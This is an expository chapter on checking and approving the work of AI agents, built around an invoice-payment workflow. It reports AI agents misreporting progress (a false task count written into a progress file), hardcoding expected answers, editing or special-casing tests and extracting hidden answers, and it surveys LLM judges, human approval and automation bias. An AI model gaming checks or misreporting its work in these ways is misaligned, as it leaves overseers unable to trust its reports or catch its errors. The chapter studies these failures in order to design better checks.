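An agent that takes over work usually can't see the previous agent's transcript, only a summary or a progress file. If either contains a false claim, the new agent has no obvious reason to doubt it.

Yang and colleagues describe a small case in which an agent added four files to a project's list of six pending tasks and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. It also wrote the wrong number in the project's progress file. When the user asked where the extra tasks had come from, the agent counted again, found ten, and corrected the file. If the user hadn't asked, the next session would have started with a count that included four tasks that didn't exist.

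Nobody has measured how often such errors affect later work, and Yang and colleagues leave that question to future research. But there is some evidence that agents accept these claims. In the experiment on missing records described earlier, a claim that someone had already checked the record changed what agents did. The word "checked" in a progress file could have the same effect.

A false report can also pass from one agent to another within a single run. Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the rest.

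| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that missed at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of those reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |
| Planted defects found | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegation improved the work and made misleading reports rarer overall. But when a review still had gaps, the main agent was even less likely to reveal them. It may not have known about them, since it often works from its subagents' summaries. Some agents do check their subagents' work. In one complete review, Claude Fable 5 used six subagents and then compared every serious finding with the source code before reporting it.

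In the invoice workflow, a false claim could spread within a week. On Monday night the agent opens 12 of 31 delivery notes, pays all 31 invoices and writes "delivery notes checked" in the memory file. On Tuesday night a new run handles a corrected invoice for one of those orders, reads that entry and doesn't open the delivery note again. On Friday another agent reads the file and tells the finance director that the company has confirmed all of the week's deliveries. Three documents now agree, but only because they all rely on Monday's false entry.

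Comparing each report with its transcript would catch the error only in Monday's report. Tuesday's agent read in a file that someone had checked the notes, so its transcript supports the claim it repeats.

A false "paid" in the memory file can do more damage. The loop processes only new invoices, so every later run skips one marked as paid, even if the bank rejected the transfer. Unless the company takes the payment status from the bank instead of the agent's notes, the invoice will stay unpaid until the supplier phones to ask for the money.

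## Choosing an automatic check

If the loop looked up each payment in the bank's records before marking an invoice as paid, a rejected transfer would show up the next day, regardless of what the agent had written. That lookup is an automatic check, meaning any test, model or measurement that accepts or rejects the agent's work without a person. The kinds of automatic check differ mainly in the information they use.

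### Four kinds of check

| Check | Information it uses | An error it can catch | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | Whatever is in the agent's context | A slip that the agent notices on rereading | Anything the agent got wrong without noticing |
| An LLM judge that reads the transcript | The agent's messages, tool calls and tool results | "All delivery notes checked" when the agent opened only 12 | A transfer that the bank rejects after the run |
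| Tests on the product | The finished work, here the list of payments | €4,810 paid instead of €4,180 | The supplier's old bank account, if the tests use the same outdated file |
| A measurement of the outside world | The bank's record of settled payments | A rejected transfer or a double payment | Payment for chairs that never arrived, unless someone also counts the chairs |

The checks lower in the table usually take more money, work or time. An agent can judge its own work for a few cents, but someone has to write the tests, and the bank may take a day to report a rejected transfer. Measuring the outcome can also be risky. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that diagnose computer outages, where the only way to confirm a diagnosis is to attempt the repair.

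An LLM judge is attractive because it needs only text. If it makes mistakes, the company can switch to a stronger model or give it more text. In July 2026, Park and Choi, two independent researchers, tested whether a good enough judge can replace a measurement.

### A sign-up page with simulated visitors

They had an agent edit the sign-up pages of a web app so that more visitors would sign up. Each cycle went like this:

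1. The agent changes the pages, the sign-up steps or the text, and explains why the change should help.
2. A check accepts or rejects the change.
3. A simulator works out how many visitors would sign up with and without the change. This happens even when the check doesn't use the number.
4. An accepted change goes live. If the check rejects the change, the harness undoes it and gives the agent feedback for the next cycle.

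The simulated visitors responded to four properties of a page: whether it had a clear sign-up button, how large it was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The same visitors came back every cycle within a run, so chance couldn't make a bad change look good. The agent had no network connection to the simulator. The researchers confirmed this before every run by having the agent try, and fail, to fetch a secret text from the simulator's machine.

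The experiment compared three checks. The first relied on the agent's own verdict and accepted any change that the agent made and justified. The second used an LLM judge, a stronger model than the agent, which received the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but no sign-up numbers. Its prompt included an instruction to reject by default and a warning that decorative additions could make the page heavier and reduce sign-ups. The third accepted a change only if sign-ups rose in the simulator.

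Each of the three arrangements had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups didn't rise in 56% of them.

| Check | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted changes that lowered sign-ups | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| LLM judge | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
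| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The sign-up figures are averages over three runs, and the starting figure was 33.3. The 0% follows from the check's design rather than being a finding, because this check accepted only changes that raised sign-ups.

In one run that relied on the agent's verdict, the first three changes removed steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer endorsements, an email field and a testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91. Once it had made the obvious changes, the agent had no way to tell whether a new one would help or hurt, and it reported all six as improvements.

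The judge did better than the agent, but 4 of the 9 changes it accepted lowered sign-ups. It also rejected 3 of the 8 changes that would have raised them, so a stricter judge would probably have rejected more good changes. Its reasons sounded sensible even when it was wrong. For example, it accepted a new banner with a list of benefits because the design looked clean, but sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but it couldn't tell how much visitors minded that size.

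Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task where the files contained the answer. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. This time, every change the judge accepted brought the page closer to these requirements. Half of the changes accepted on the agent's own verdict still did not.

This pilot study, published as a preprint, used one agent model and three runs per arrangement. The judge's 44% is based on nine accepted changes, and the rate ranged from 33% to 67% across runs. Real visitors also respond less predictably than simulated ones. Park and Choi chose what the simulated visitors cared about, so a sceptic could say they designed the simulation so that attractive additions would fail. They reply that, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas experts liked failed to help in real website experiments. That makes the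 direction of the result plausible, but the percentages apply only to this simulator.

They also changed their definition of false progress. Their original plan counted an accepted change only if it had exactly no effect, and by that rule all three checks would have scored zero. The new definition also counts harmful changes, which is reasonable because losing sign-ups is worse than having no effect, and they disclose the revision. The comparison between the two tasks is still useful because the judge stayed the same and only the location of the evidence changed.

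### Where LLM judges do well

Judges were much more successful at finding cheating in computer programs. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left most of the tests in a folder where the agents could read and edit them. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by changing the tests. An LLM judge then read the problem and the finished program, but not the transcript.

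The researchers confirmed 12 cases of cheating among 308 programs from two of the agents. On the 145 clearly defined problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. On nine problems with faulty or overly narrow tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases, though most of these were debatable. Twelve cases are too few to rank good judges. The researchers also mostly reviewed programs that some check had flagged, so they may have missed some cheating.

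Each problem had up to ten tests hidden from the agents, and these tests added little to the judge's results. Some programs that took no shortcuts failed a hidden test because they were slow or didn't handle a rare case. Three programs by Claude Code passed every test with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem.

This result seems to differ from the sign-up experiment's because the judges needed different evidence. A judge can find a list of copied answers by reading a program, but can't find out how many people will sign up by reading a web page. Park and Choi also interpret EvilGenie this way, as a case like their second task. Advani's judges had a problem similar to the one with the web page when they had to decide from a transcript whether a database was correct.

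Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger ones. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found this in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered tests to contradict the written task, so that any program that passed must have violated the task. Claude models that looked for such violations caught 86–89% of them in short programming problems but only 42–65% in projects with many files. In one case, the judge accepted an agent's claim that the wrong behaviour was for "backward compatibility".

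Before relying on a judge, it helps to ask whether a careful person could make the same judgment from the same material. For the invoices, a judge can probably tell whether the agent's question on the exceptions list is specific enough for a bookkeeper to answer, but not whether the supplier has received the money.

### Passing the tests without doing the work

Copying the expected answers into a program is an example of specification gaming, which means meeting a success criterion literally without achieving what it was meant to measure. It doesn't require bad intent. In the sign-up experiment, the agent removed the email confirmation step, and sign-ups rose by 7. The judge rejected the change because it would bring in unverified accounts. That rejection counted as a mistake in the experiment, but a real company might well have agreed with it.

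*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with two sets of tests. Agents had to write 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. They could run visible tests, which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would, without adding requirements. The measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, which should be zero for a program that meets the specification.

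The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored results. This code passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The harness kept the fake one because it chose versions by their score on the visible tests.

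Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, features worked alone but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping function couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", but that term is too broad, since an agent may simply have been unable to do better. In either case, the visible score is misleading for someone who has to rely on the program.

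The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The trend is loose, since program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but you couldn't tell from the visible tests because nearly all models did about equally well on them.

Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on a database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler.

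A large test collection can also leave out an entire kind of case. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard collection contained only valid programs. Similarly, if every test invoice should be paid, an agent that pays everything gets a perfect score.

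### Faulty tests invite cheating

Agents cheated much more often when the tests were faulty or too narrow. In EvilGenie, the three agents copied in expected answers in about 1% of attempts on the 145 clear problems, but in a third of attempts on the nine problems with such tests. Some of those tests accepted only one of several correct answers, so an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. Nine problems is a small sample, but the same agents attempted both sets, which supports the view that poor success criteria cause failures that people might blame on the model.

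ImpossibleBench gave agents deliberately wrong tests and told them to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if the two conflicted. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 still passed the tests in 76% of the multi-file tasks, but in only 2.9% of the short ones. Some of the methods are hard to excuse, even if a test can sometimes reflect what the owner wants better than an old description does. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any text, and another model counted how often a test called its function so that it could return a different answer the second time.

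Zhong and colleagues tried several countermeasures with these 2025 models:

- **Clearer instructions.** On short tasks with contradictory tests, a prompt that told the agent to stop and explain the conflict cut GPT-5's cheating from over 85% to 1%. On multi-file tasks a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%.
- **Less access to the tests.** Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer normal tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them preserved normal performance and prevented edits, though agents could still write special cases for the tests.
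- **A way out.** When agents could end the run by asking for a person, GPT-5's cheating on multi-file tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one line of a success criterion. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task didn't allow. It then calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

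| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model and its answers were the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this requirement didn't change its conclusions.

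The invoice company can get the same effect on a single night. Suppose the agent pays 28 of 33 invoices correctly, puts 3 unclear ones on the exceptions list and pays 2 with a delivery charge that nobody agreed to. If a listed invoice counts as a success, the agent scores 94%. If only correct payments count, it scores 85%. If nobody has decided whether delivery charges are acceptable, someone could count all 33 invoices as successes and report 100%. The company should settle these cases before it compares two models, because the scoring rule could change the result more than the choice of model does.

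### Asking the agent to check itself

An easier option is to have the agent review and correct its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Those models are long out of date, so the result alone shows little about current agents.

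Later results are similar. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results of self-correction without outside information "mixed and often negative", but outside or stronger feedback helped in every comparison it lists. In one of them, GPT-4 repaired 33.3% of faulty programs with its own feedback and 52.6% with feedback from people. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li (2026) found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. The errors that strong models still make seem harder for them to fix.

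Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this on agents with late-2025 models, in an earlier study included with SpecBench. Agents trying to speed up code for graphics chips sometimes had to review their own history for signs that they were exploiting the test. Without these reviews, 78.5% of attempts improved the visible score but not real performance. A review after each new best score lowered that share to 59.1%, but on a set of scheduling and packing problems, the same routine raised it from 44.1% to 64.8%. Reviews at random moments helped on the chip code when they followed 15% of the steps, but not 10% or 20%, which suggests that the benefit isn't dependable.

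An agent can catch slips by rereading its work, and newer models may catch more. But rereading gives the agent no new information, unlike a test result or a message from the bank.

### Building the check for the invoices

**The check should use records instead of the agent's report.** Each morning, ordinary software compares the invoices the company logged, the payments the bank received and the exceptions list. Every invoice should have either exactly one payment, for the right amount and to the account in the supplier file, or one entry on the exceptions list. This catches the €4,810 payment and the double payment. The software repeats the comparison when the bank reports which transfers have settled, and invoices are marked "paid" in the memory file only after that. For the delivery notes, the software counts the lookups in the harness's log instead of relying on the agent's "all checked".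 The agent must not be able to edit any of the records the software uses, except to add entries to the exceptions list.

**Hidden tests.** Once a week, the company can run the agent on a test copy of its systems with 20 invented invoices. The agent should refuse about half of them, for example because they include a delivery charge, list a new bank account or have already been paid. The expected answers belong on a machine that the agent can't reach. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to reveal hidden tests and to extract source code containing an expected answer, so putting the answers in another folder isn't enough. If the company adds a failed case to the agent's instruction, that case is no longer hidden and needs a replacement.

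The company can test the check by copying a month of correct records and planting errors in them, such as swapped digits, missing invoices and rejected transfers. It then counts how many errors the check catches and how many correct invoices the check flags. As with the agent's own trial, a check that catches 30 out of 30 errors of one kind could still have a miss rate of up to about 10% for that kind.

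The share of errors a check catches and the share of correct items it flags both affect how much work is left for people. Suppose 12 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, and the check catches 90% of the errors but also flags 2% of the correct invoices. People then have to look at about 31 invoices, 11 of which are wrong, and about one error gets through. If the check caught only half the errors, six would get through.

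The company should also try the check on a run in which the agent does nothing. Zhong and colleagues did this with their multi-file tasks, removing any altered test that unchanged code could pass. An agent that puts every invoice on the exceptions list would pass the morning comparison, so the check must also confirm that each listed invoice has the problem the agent gives as its reason.

**A loop should stop when its measure stops improving**, because more attempts don't reliably bring better work. In the study of chip code, the gap between apparent and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. In ImpossibleBench, letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised their average success on normal multi-file tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

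Suppose the invoice loop starts with 33 invoices, and 6, 4, 4 and 4 remain after successive passes. The loop should stop after those two passes without progress and put the last four on the exceptions list. Another pass is unlikely to produce a missing delivery note, and it gives the agent another chance to try something it shouldn't. The check has to accept a properly listed invoice as finished work, or the agent has a reason to pay it anyway.

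When a loop keeps improving one product, such as the sign-up page, the harness should save the version with the best measured result and return to it at the end. The agent may not need to know the score. Final sign-ups averaged 110 when Park and Choi told the agent only whether each change had passed, and 113 when they also gave it the scores. Withholding the score also makes it harder for the agent to learn how to game the measure.

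Real measurements take longer than simulated ones. If 5% of visitors normally sign up, 1,000 visitors can bring anywhere from about 36 to 64 sign-ups by chance alone. A check that accepts every rise would accept many useless changes, so the company should decide in advance how many visitors to wait for and how large a rise to require.

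## Approving actions before they take effect

The morning comparison can show that the agent paid the chair supplier twice, but by then the money has gone. The company may want a person to approve or refuse payments like that before they go out. The agent prepares the payment at two in the morning, the harness holds it, and the accounts manager releases or refuses it at nine. The lookups still run unattended.

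Approval works only if the harness waits for the answer before letting the agent act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request made after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

### Single actions, whole plans and exceptions

When a person approves actions individually, the harness stops before each tool call that could do harm and shows them the call. If the agent is paying invoices, the person sees the exact payment and can notice that it is €4,810 when the invoice is for €4,180, but they have to make at least one decision for every invoice.

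With plan approval, the agent lists what it intends to do, and a person approves or rejects the whole run at once. But someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later call. For example, the agent could swap two digits while carrying out the plan "Pay the matching invoices." The company can avoid most of this problem by having the agent finish its lookups first and present the plan as a list of 31 exact payments. The harness then makes only the payments on the list, and requires new approval if an amount or account changes.

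The third option is approval by exception. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a harness that first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sends whatever is left to a person. The company could forbid changes to the supplier file, allow lookups and small payments to established accounts, and send everything else to the accounts manager. The rules need to be strict enough to catch harmful actions without again sending the manager too many requests.

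### Which actions need a person

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) names financial transfers, deletion, the handling of passwords and other credentials, permission changes and messages to outsiders as actions that need an explicit rule for oversight. These actions are hard to undo, or they affect people who didn't ask for them:

- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting old purchase orders.
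- **Payments**, because the company may not get the money back.
- **Messages to outsiders.** If the agent promises a supplier early payment, the company can apologise, but it can't unsend the email.
- **Changes to shared systems**, such as the supplier file.

Making an action reversible often takes less effort than having someone approve it. The same paper recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where possible. A delay also helps, such as the 48 hours Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion. Low-risk steps like lookups may need only a log.

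### What the approver needs to see

To make a real decision, the approver needs to know the target of the action, its scope, the reason for it and the way back. Suppose the agent wants to pay for another 60 chairs:

| | Bare request | Request with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Pay supplier invoice" | €6,270 to the chair supplier, into an account that someone added to the supplier file on Tuesday |
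| Scope | Nothing | One payment, the second to this supplier this week, for a weekly total of €10,450 |
| Reason | "Invoice matches order" | The order and the delivery note both show 60 chairs at €104.50 |
| Way back | Nothing | The company can cancel until 4 p.m. After that, it has to ask the supplier to return the money |

Only the second version gives an approver a reason to phone the supplier about the new account, and an approver who sees it probably will.

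*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes to the many uninformative requests.

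As with the automatic check, the reason should come from the company's records, not from the agent. People may not read long explanations anyway. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the reasoning agents displayed because it took too much time or contained too much information.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the approver's display matters. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only the request can't know that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

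The team divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
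| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. Adding the sentence about the consequence may have reduced bad approvals further, but with 20 people per display this is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. The added sentence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the two fuller displays.

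The sentences in the study were always correct. In real use, software has to produce them, and the team's monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues warn that a sentence that sounds confident but is wrong could mislead approvers, and they haven't tested whether people would notice the error.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Anthropic attributes these rates to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

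The approval rate alone doesn't show how well people review requests, because it doesn't measure the share of bad requests they stop. Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests are bad. A careful approver who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93%, but so does a careless one who refuses 70 at random and stops only about five of the bad ones. If only 30 requests are bad, even a perfect approver approves 97%. Anthropic itself concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

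Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of single requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. That may be right, but people can also reject a safe plan because they dislike it.

### How many bad requests people stop

To measure how often people refuse bad requests, someone has to plant requests known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

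Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only 6 cases it approved a command that the tester had rejected.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. People guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused safe commands in this experiment. An earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees.

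In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

Of 18 actions, seven went too far. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of those seven. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and left the other 10 for people to review, including all seven that went too far. This group stopped only 53.9% of the seven and approved the rest.

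A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They stopped about 40% of the seven actions. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that approved everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but few people would mind.

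| Who decided | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt in each session | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short description | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, consequence stated | Half | 75.8% |

The people, tasks and definitions of "bad" differ across the table, so it can't show which kind of approval works best. People who see a bad request every minute or so have more reason to be suspicious than an accounts manager who sees one a month. For rare errors, Anthropic's low figure may be the closest to real work, despite the artificial setting.

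### Ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring. She cited Mackworth's vigilance experiments, in which people watched for rare signals, and concluded that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little happens on the screen. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

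Operators who only monitor also lose practice. Their manual skills decline, and when something goes wrong they need time to work out the plant's state. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People used an expert system for a navigation task, and when it failed, those who had understood the situation less well took longer to decide, most likely because they had switched from working on the task to passively following it.

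Unlike a plant operator watching a quiet screen, an approver has to make a decision on each request, but may still lose the knowledge needed to make it well. A bookkeeper who has only approved payments for a year, for example, may no longer know what an office chair should cost. Processing a few invoices by hand every week would help.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid manipulative web pages, but it narrowed their attention and added mental load.

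### Amazon's argument against approving everything

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, applied a similar argument to agents. He compared approvers to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day and stop responding after enough false ones (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He said that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but soon do a poor job. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reported that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree.

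*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of Amazon Web Services' reply to a US government inquiry, warns that if every action needs approval, people approve by reflex and take the blame for a job they were bound to fail at. It proposes fixed controls outside the model that limit which tools, operations and data the agent can reach. It also recommends giving agents more autonomy one type of operation at a time, based on their record. The company using the agent records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the agent's recommendations hold up, the company can replace approval beforehand with review afterwards for that type of operation, and it can require approval again if results get worse.

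AWS still has people decide on payments, sensitive messages to outsiders and changes to valuable production data. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) recommends that security teams divide work in a similar way, with AI doing high-volume, reversible tasks and people approving anything that could disrupt operations or cause irreversible damage. The companies that criticise constant approval therefore mostly object to approving routine actions.

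Anthropic's experiment supports part of Brandwine's argument. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people. Even the early figure is very low, so repetition within the session can't be the main reason testers failed to stop these commands. The artificial setting and the lack of evidence in the prompt probably contributed.

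It also isn't clear that fewer requests make people more careful. Participants in Yan's second group saw 10 requests instead of 18 and were no better at stopping the bad ones. The session took about 11 minutes, though, which is too short to show much about fatigue.

Amazon and Anthropic both sell agents that get more done when nobody has to approve each step, so their arguments need independent tests. Automated approvers also make mistakes. The earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic says the approver usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. If someone asks an agent to "clean up" some code, only that person knows whether they meant it to overwrite the shared history, which is a good reason to have a person approve the few actions where consent matters most.

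### How many approvals one person can handle

One bookkeeper could approve the invoice company's 1,000 monthly payments, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. If the company started processing invoices for other firms and its agents made 100 payment requests an hour, approving them at the same pace would take 200 minutes of work every hour. That would occupy 3.3 people without a break.

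Two minutes is longer than people took in the experiments. One person could just about keep up at the 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for their fullest display. But those volunteers had all the evidence on one screen, and an approver who has to open the invoice and the order will need longer.

The company can reduce the number of approvals by requiring them only above a certain amount. Suppose that in a typical hour 60 requests are for up to €500 and total €12,000, another 30 are for up to €5,000 and total €45,000, and the largest 10 total €150,000.

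| Payments that need approval | Requests per hour | People needed | Share of the money covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 3.3 | 100% |
| Above €500 | 40 | 1.3 | 94% |
| Above €5,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 72% |

A threshold of €5,000 saves the work of three people, but €57,000 an hour then goes out without approval. Whether that is sensible depends on the automatic check, which now has to run before the payment. If one payment in 1,000 is still wrong after the check, and the money is lost each time, the company loses an average of €57 an hour on the smaller payments. Three approvers at €40 an hour cost €120, so even perfect approvers would cost more than they saved. If 12 in 1,000 are wrong and nothing catches them, the loss is €684 an hour, and the three approvers pay for themselves once they stop about 18% of the wrong payments, a share Anthropic's testers would not have reached.

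The first payment to a new or changed account should also require approval, however small it is, because later payments will go to the same account. Two such payments an hour below the threshold would raise the review load from 20 minutes to 24. The threshold should also apply to each supplier's total for the day, since ten payments of €900 add up to €9,000.

The company can measure its approvers the way Anthropic measured its testers. Ten requests an hour come to about 400 a week. To these, the company can add four invented requests a week that an approver should refuse, for example because the account is new or the delivery note is missing. The harness never sends these payments. After two months, the company will have about 30 results, which give a rough estimate of how many bad requests its approvers stop. If they stop only a few, the company should improve the information they see before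 it adds more approvers.

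## Reviewing finished work

If the company requires approval only for payments above €5,000, most payments go out before anyone has seen them. Reviewing some of them afterwards can't stop a wrong payment, but the company may still get the money back and can fix the cause before the agent repeats the mistake. A review can also find errors the automatic check missed and give a rough idea of how many there are.

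### Starting from the records

A reviewer who opens the agent's message first reads "€4,180 paid for 40 chairs" and then looks for something to confirm it. It's safer to work in the opposite order:

1. Open the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier file, and work out how much the company should have paid and into which account.
2. Look up the actual payment in the bank's records.
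3. Compare the two.
4. Read the agent's message last, to see whether it describes what happened.

Agents' reports are a poor place to start a review because they can be misleading, as OverclaimBench showed. People who see an answer first are also less likely to notice that it's wrong.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to checking invoices. In it, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and one figure, and participants judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers planted the wrong figures, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables.

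| Error in the figure | How often people caught it | A similar error on an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| A slip such as two swapped digits | 82% | €4,810 instead of €4,180 |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | The price from an old order |
| A figure that broke one of the rules for the task | 31% | A delivery charge that nobody ordered |

People missed more than two thirds of the errors that required them to apply a rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They also rejected good work. Only 21% accepted a table whose emissions figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of measuring those emissions.

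Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested figure, so we can't tell how many errors people would have made without one. The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, not bookkeepers. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, but people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants did, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. If missed errors are more expensive than false alarms, as they usually are with payments, the reviewer should be able to mark an invoice as wrong with one click and leave the correction to someone else.

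### How strongly a wrong answer pulls

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. They may act on wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

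| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
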